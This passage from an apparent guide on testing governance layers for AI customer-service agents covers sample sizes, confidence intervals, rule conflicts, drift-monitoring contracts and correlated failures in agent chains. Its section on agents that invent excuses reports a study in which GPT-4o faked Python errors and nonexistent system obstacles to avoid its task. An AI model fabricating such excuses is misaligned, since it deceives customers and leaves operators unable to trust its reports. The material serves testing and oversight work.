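| Abandoned tasks | Tasks that the agent, the customer or a time limit ended without a result |

Dividing the total cost by the number of compliant completions gives the cost of each useful result. If 1,000 requests cost $200 without the layer and yield 800 compliant completions, each completion costs $0.25. If the same requests cost $300 with the layer and yield 780, each completion costs about $0.38. Tasks that a person finished need a separate count, because including them would overstate how well the agent works with the layer.

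A test has to count every task started, including those that time out or return nothing. If a governance layer causes timeouts and the operator drops those runs, the results won't show the lost capability. Bhardwaj and colleagues planned 2,000 runs with one Meta model but could score only 635, mostly because the model returned empty text. They warn that the model might also have failed the task in many of the missing runs, so the scored runs may not be typical. Their software also marks an action as "unevaluated" when a check is inconclusive, because counting it as compliant would overstate the agent's reliability.

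### How many tasks the test needs

Suppose the agent completes 80% of tasks without the layer and 77% with it. The operator wants an 80% chance of detecting this drop, called 80% power, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. If each version gets its own random set of tasks, the number needed per version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

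where p₁ and p₂ are the two completion rates, 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and 0.84 from the power. This gives 7.85 × (0.160 + 0.177) / 0.0009 ≈ 2,940 tasks per version.

Pairing, in which both versions attempt the same tasks, can reduce this number because some tasks are easy for both versions and some are too hard for both. Only tasks with different results help to show which version is better. If d is the share of such tasks, the test needs roughly

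n = 7.85 × d / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Completed only without the layer | Completed only with the layer | d | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18.4% | 15.4% | 33.8% | 2,950 |
| 7.5% | 4.5% | 12% | 1,050 |
| 4% | 1% | 5% | 440 |

The loss is three points in every row. In the top row, the two results on a task are no more alike than results on two random tasks, so pairing them has no benefit.

The saving depends on how consistent the agent is. GPT-5.5's outcome consistency on τ-bench's airline tasks implies that two runs of the same task end differently about 11% of the time, even when nothing has changed. A value of d near 12% is therefore realistic for a good agent that runs each task once per version. Running each task five times per version and comparing the averages cuts the variance from the agent's randomness to a fifth. But running 26 tasks 100 times each gives a precise answer only about those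 26 tasks and leaves the effect on other requests uncertain, so the runs can't be counted as 2,600 independent tasks.

### Why "no significant difference" proves little

Suppose the operator tests only 100 separate tasks per version, and the layer lowers completion from 80% to 77%. The chance of a statistically significant result is about 8%, barely above the 5% chance of a false alarm when the layer is harmless. In the other 92% of tests, the operator could truthfully report no significant difference.

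If both versions completed 80 of their 100 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from a loss of 11 percentage points to a gain of 11. The layer might therefore cause no loss, or it might be preventing the agent from completing one task in ten.

Before testing a layer, the operator should decide how large a loss in capability is acceptable. The layer passes only if the whole confidence interval for the loss lies below that limit. If the limit is three percentage points and the layer causes no loss, an agent that completes 80% of tasks needs about 2,790 tasks per version for an 80% chance of passing. If both versions run the same tasks and their results differ on 12% of them, about 1,050 tasks are enough. An operator who can't run that many should publish the interval and accept that the loss may exceed the limit.

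The average can also hide the loss of one kind of task. If reports of injuries make up 1% of requests and the new layer mishandles all of them, the completion rate falls by at most one percentage point. The operator should read the tasks the agent usually completed without the layer and never completed with it, since a few similar failures may reveal a faulty rule that is not visible in the overall rate.

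### When agents invent excuses

An agent may hide a lost capability by giving a false reason for not doing its job. Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) of J.P. Morgan AI Research studied this in *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* Their study began with a trial of a banking agent running on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The agent had to check a one-time password before showing billing data. After trying several tricks that failed, a user wrote that the connection to the model would be lost unless the agent revealed the information. The agent replied three times with what looked like a Python error message. When the user offered to provide the password, it carried on as normal.

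According to Rodríguez and colleagues, no such error had occurred. They call the invention of outside obstacles "constraint-evasive fabrication". They call its extreme form, a faked crash, "thanatosis", after animals that play dead.

In a controlled test, the researchers gave GPT-4o the job of helping customers with billing, while a program blocked the step needed to open the billing data. A second model played an increasingly frustrated customer, and its instructions never mentioned system faults. The researchers raised the pressure over nine levels, from 0 to 8. Levels 0 to 3 left every honest reply open. From level 4, warnings about violations discouraged the agent from revealing data. Level 5 removed the data and stopped the agent from saying it was only an AI, level 6 ruled out citing bank policy, and level 7 ruled out taking back earlier claims.

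| Level | Agent turns | Turns with a fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 360 | 0 |
| 4 | 60 | 0 |
| 5, four long sessions | 240 | 14 (6%) |
| 7, four long sessions | 240 | 71 (30%) |

The agent fabricated information in six of the eight 60-turn sessions, starting between turns 11 and 32. In one conversation, it blamed a slow hand-off to a "billing module" that was not in its prompt. The zero at level 4 depends on what counts as fabrication, because the agent was already citing nonexistent audit restrictions at that level.

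Correct information didn't reliably stop the agent once it had started fabricating. The researchers inserted the customer's real balance at different points in the conversation. The agent used the balance if it had not yet fabricated anything. After one false excuse, it acknowledged the balance but still blamed the system. In all four trials with two or more earlier fabrications, it ignored the balance. Each condition had only one trial, so the exact turning point is uncertain.

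These rates can't predict how often deployed agents invent excuses. The experiments used one model, the conversations were longer than most customers would tolerate, and the feigned crash never recurred. The prompts also encouraged the behavior to some extent. Level 2 allowed the agent to offer plausible explanations, level 3 hinted at such strategies, and level 7 supplied examples. Still, the results show that an agent can obey every limit on its actions and mislead the customer about why it didn't help.

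### Finding conflicting rules and providing a way to stop

Ordinary rules can conflict so that an agent can't follow them all, even when nobody is attacking it. Suppose the shop tells its agent to load the order before paying a refund, never to discuss internal systems, never to pass a customer to someone else, and always to resolve the request. If the order database goes down, the agent can't resolve a refund request without breaking another rule.

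| What the agent could do | Rule it breaks |
|---|---|
| Pay the refund anyway | Load the order first |
| Say that the order system is down | Don't discuss internal systems |
| Promise that a colleague will reply | Don't pass the customer on |
| Say that it can't help at the moment | Always resolve the request |
| Claim that the customer's bank is blocking the refund | None that the gate can check |

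Each rule looks reasonable, and the conflict appears only when a tool fails. Gu and Zhu's procedure for computing a maximally permissive gate can find some of these traps, because it identifies states from which a run can't finish. To do so, it needs a model of the system that includes tool failures as events and the agent's replies as actions.

Conflicts between rules about wording are easier to find by testing. The operator can switch off each tool in turn, withhold each approval, and read what the agent tells the customer. If the agent reports a timeout but the log shows that the call succeeded, the agent's explanation is false. Rodríguez and colleagues suggest two checks that they did not test. One is to have a second model compare an agent's claims with the system's real state. The other is to check before each reply that the active rules can all be satisfied together, and to pass the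 case to a person if they can't.

The rules should also treat stopping honestly without a solution as a valid way to end a case. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes contracts for business agents that list the acceptable outcomes for each task, which may include a valid solution, a qualified abstention or an escalation. Xiao and colleagues separate what the agent's environment must provide from what the agent must do. At the refund desk, the contract could assume that the order database works and require the agent to keep refunds within the limit. If the database fails, fixed code could queue the case and send the customer a message such as "I can't open your order right now, so I can't decide on the refund. A person will reply by tomorrow."

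One result from the bank study supports this approach. When the researchers repeated the test at level 5 with five different roles, the only agent that didn't fabricate was a compliance officer, whose formal style let it decline honestly with replies such as "I am not authorised to comment". But this is a single observation, and nobody has yet compared the same agent with and without a permitted way to stop.

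A test should count an honest stop as correct only when the rules prevent the agent from completing the task. Otherwise, an agent could score well by stopping every time. Rodríguez and colleagues warn that an attacker could study refusals to work out the rules, so the agent's message when it stops shouldn't recite them.

### Contracts that measure drift

After release, the operator doesn't have an answer key for each request, so it can't calculate compliant completion automatically. It can have people check a random sample of closed cases, and it can track refusals, escalations, retries and abandoned tasks in all closed cases.

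*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes software that checks an agent at every step against a four-part contract. Preconditions must be true before the agent starts, invariants apply to its state, governance rules apply to its actions, and recovery steps specify what happens after a lapse. Rules can be hard, meaning a single violation breaks the contract, or soft, meaning the agent can correct a lapse. For the shop, the $100 limit would be a hard rule, while a polite tone would be a soft one because the agent can correct a rude reply in its next message.

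The software combines rule-breaking and unusual behavior into a drift score. With the default weights, the score at step t is

D(t) = 0.6 × (weighted share of rules broken) + 0.4 × JSD(recent actions, reference actions)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) here measures how much the agent's recent mix of actions differs from its mix in a session known to be good. It can rise before the agent breaks any rule, so Bhardwaj treats it as an early warning.

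Suppose lookups made up 60% of the refund agent's actions in the reference session, refunds 30% and escalations 10%. After an update, the shares are 60%, 10% and 30%, so three times as many cases go to a person. The divergence is about 0.075, which gives a drift score of only 0.03 if the agent breaks no rules. Breaking one of ten equally weighted rules would add 0.06. The operator should therefore track divergence and rule-breaking separately, along with the number of escalations. A rise in divergence may also have a harmless cause, such as more returns after a holiday.

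Bhardwaj's guarantee, called (p, δ, k)-satisfaction, has two conditions:

P(the agent breaks no hard rule during the session) ≥ p

P(whenever soft compliance falls below 1 − δ, it is back to at least 1 − δ within k steps) ≥ p

With p = 0.95, δ = 0.1 and k = 3, the agent keeps every hard rule in at least 95% of sessions. In at least 95% of sessions, it recovers within three steps whenever it meets fewer than 90% of the soft rules. Different sessions may fail each condition, so both conditions may hold together in only 90% of sessions.

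The allowance for recovery makes long sessions much easier to guarantee. An agent that complies at each step with 99% probability has only a 36.6% chance of getting through 100 independent steps without a lapse. If recovery repairs 95% of lapses, the chance that no lapse goes unrepaired is at least

1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.95

This argument applies only to rules whose violations the agent can repair. For example, the agent can make up for a rude message by apologizing, but an apology doesn't recover a $900 refund.

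Bhardwaj also models drift as a random process in which a steady push α moves the agent away from its contract and recovery pulls it back at rate γ. Average drift then settles at α/γ. The theorem's simplest condition, γ > α, keeps this average below 1, which is a weak guarantee because the drift score can't exceed 1 anyway. A measured ratio of 0.2 would be more informative, if the agent's drift follows this process.

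In 1,980 sessions with seven models, agents with contracts complied with 88% to 100% of hard rules, and recovery succeeded 17% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. The software also detected 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session that went unnoticed without it, but this difference was almost guaranteed because the agents without contracts had no way to detect violations. The paper's headline results don't include task completion, so they don't show whether the contracts reduced capability.

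*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) objects to recovery that loosens a threshold after a violation, because an attacker could trigger it on purpose. The objection doesn't apply to the recovery steps Bhardwaj lists, which include changing the prompt, reducing the agent's autonomy, calling a person and ending the session. The paper argues that blocking too much is harmful but reversible, since a person can overturn the decision, whereas a leak or a fraudulent payment is final. However, a wrong refusal isn't always reversible, because a customer may give up without asking for a review.

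### Agents that fail together

Companies often chain agents, so that one checks an order and the next pays the refund. Bhardwaj's first paper estimates a chain's reliability by multiplying the reliabilities of its parts. Five agents that each keep their contract with 95% probability, joined by four hand-offs that each work with 98% probability, give

0.95⁵ × 0.98⁴ ≈ 0.71

The calculation assumes that the agents fail independently. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* tests this assumption with a chain of two agents on retail and financial tasks scored by ordinary code. In 6,000 runs, both agents used the same small model from Mistral. One broke its contract in 39.4% of runs and the other in 37.2%. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed in 14.6% of runs, but both failed in 36.3%. In 90% of the runs where at least one agent failed, the other did too.

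Some of this overlap could occur because the second agent receives bad work from the first. But agents that never saw each other's output also tended to fail together. Giving the second agent a different model weakened the association significantly. Choosing that model from a different company, rather than the same one, made no consistent difference.

The effect of shared failures depends on the second agent's role. If both agents must succeed, multiplying their success rates is too pessimistic here, predicting 38% success when the actual figure was 60%. The first paper warned that multiplication would be too optimistic for agents with a shared model, but the sequel proves the opposite for chains whose successes are positively related. If the second agent is a backup, multiplying the two failure rates makes the system look safer than it is. A shop that has a copy of its refund agent review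 every refund should therefore measure how many bad refunds both copies approve.

Bhardwaj and colleagues replace the assumption with measurements. They record how often each agent, each pair and each group of three succeeds on the same tasks, then calculate the minimum reliability the whole chain could have given these figures. For four agents, this minimum was 24.6% using data on single agents and pairs, and 41.2% after adding groups of three. The observed rate was 53.3%.

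They also offer a certificate for operators who check the results every day and stop testing when they like what they see, which would invalidate an ordinary significance test. To certify a success rate above 80%, the operator could start with a score of 1, multiply it by 1.125 after each success and by 0.5 after each failure, and issue the certificate when the score reaches 20. That takes 26 successes, or more if there are failures. If the chance of success, given the earlier results, never exceeds 80%, the probability of ever issuing the certificate is at most 5%.

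The certificate never expires, so it cannot serve as an alarm. In one test, it stayed valid through 340 consecutive failures, because it records only that the score once reached the threshold. To detect later failures, an operator could run a second score that rises by half after each failure and falls by an eighth after each success, and investigate when it reaches 20. Eight failures in a row would be enough to reach that level. The operator would need to restart this score regularly, because a long run of successes pushes it close to zero and delays the next alarm.

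### Google's behavioral volume

Google Research's *Probabilistic Governance and Telemetry Framework for Autonomous Agents* (2026), which Google lists as a patent, combines broad limits with this kind of monitoring. The operator gives the agent a goal and a "behavioral volume", a boundary with several dimensions within which the agent chooses its own steps. Separate software, the telemetry layer, calculates measures of how far the agent departs from its intended behavior, such as an alignment score and a "drift velocity".

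For the refund agent, the dimensions of the volume might be the amount paid, the number of steps and the number of customer records opened. A velocity could help distinguish a sudden change after an update from a gradual one. But Google's published abstract doesn't define either measure or report any tests. Like other limits, the volume wouldn't make the agent's decisions consistent with one another.

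### When to test again

Bhardwaj and colleagues state that a certificate applies only to the task mix, model versions and arrangement of agents for which the operator obtained it. The results of a capability test are limited in the same way.

| What changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The model or its version | The full comparison with and without the layer |
| A tool | Tasks that use it, including runs in which it fails |
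| A rule | A replay to find false blocks, the search for conflicts, and live runs of the affected tasks |
| The judge, its prompt or its threshold | Live runs of both ordinary tasks and tasks with violations |
| The kinds of request customers send | The full comparison on a new sample of tasks |
| Nothing known, but escalations or abandoned tasks rise | A review of recent cases, then the tests that fit the cause |

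For small changes, the operator can keep a fixed set of tasks and require a minimum pass rate. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for retesting agents after changes, passes an agent only if the lower confidence limit of its pass rate meets the requirement. If the operator requires 90%, an agent that succeeds in 95 of 100 runs narrowly fails, because its one-sided 95% lower limit is 89.8%. It would pass with 96 successes.

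A new model calls for the full comparison because it can change both how much the layer helps and how much capability it takes away. In the airline tests by Hong and colleagues, GPT-5 broke the rules far less often than GPT-4o even without a gate. With a better model, a gate has fewer violations to stop, but a badly written rule may still block the same valid requests. The shop might then remove a judge that now blocks more good refunds than bad ones, but it should keep the $100 gate, which stops even rare violations.
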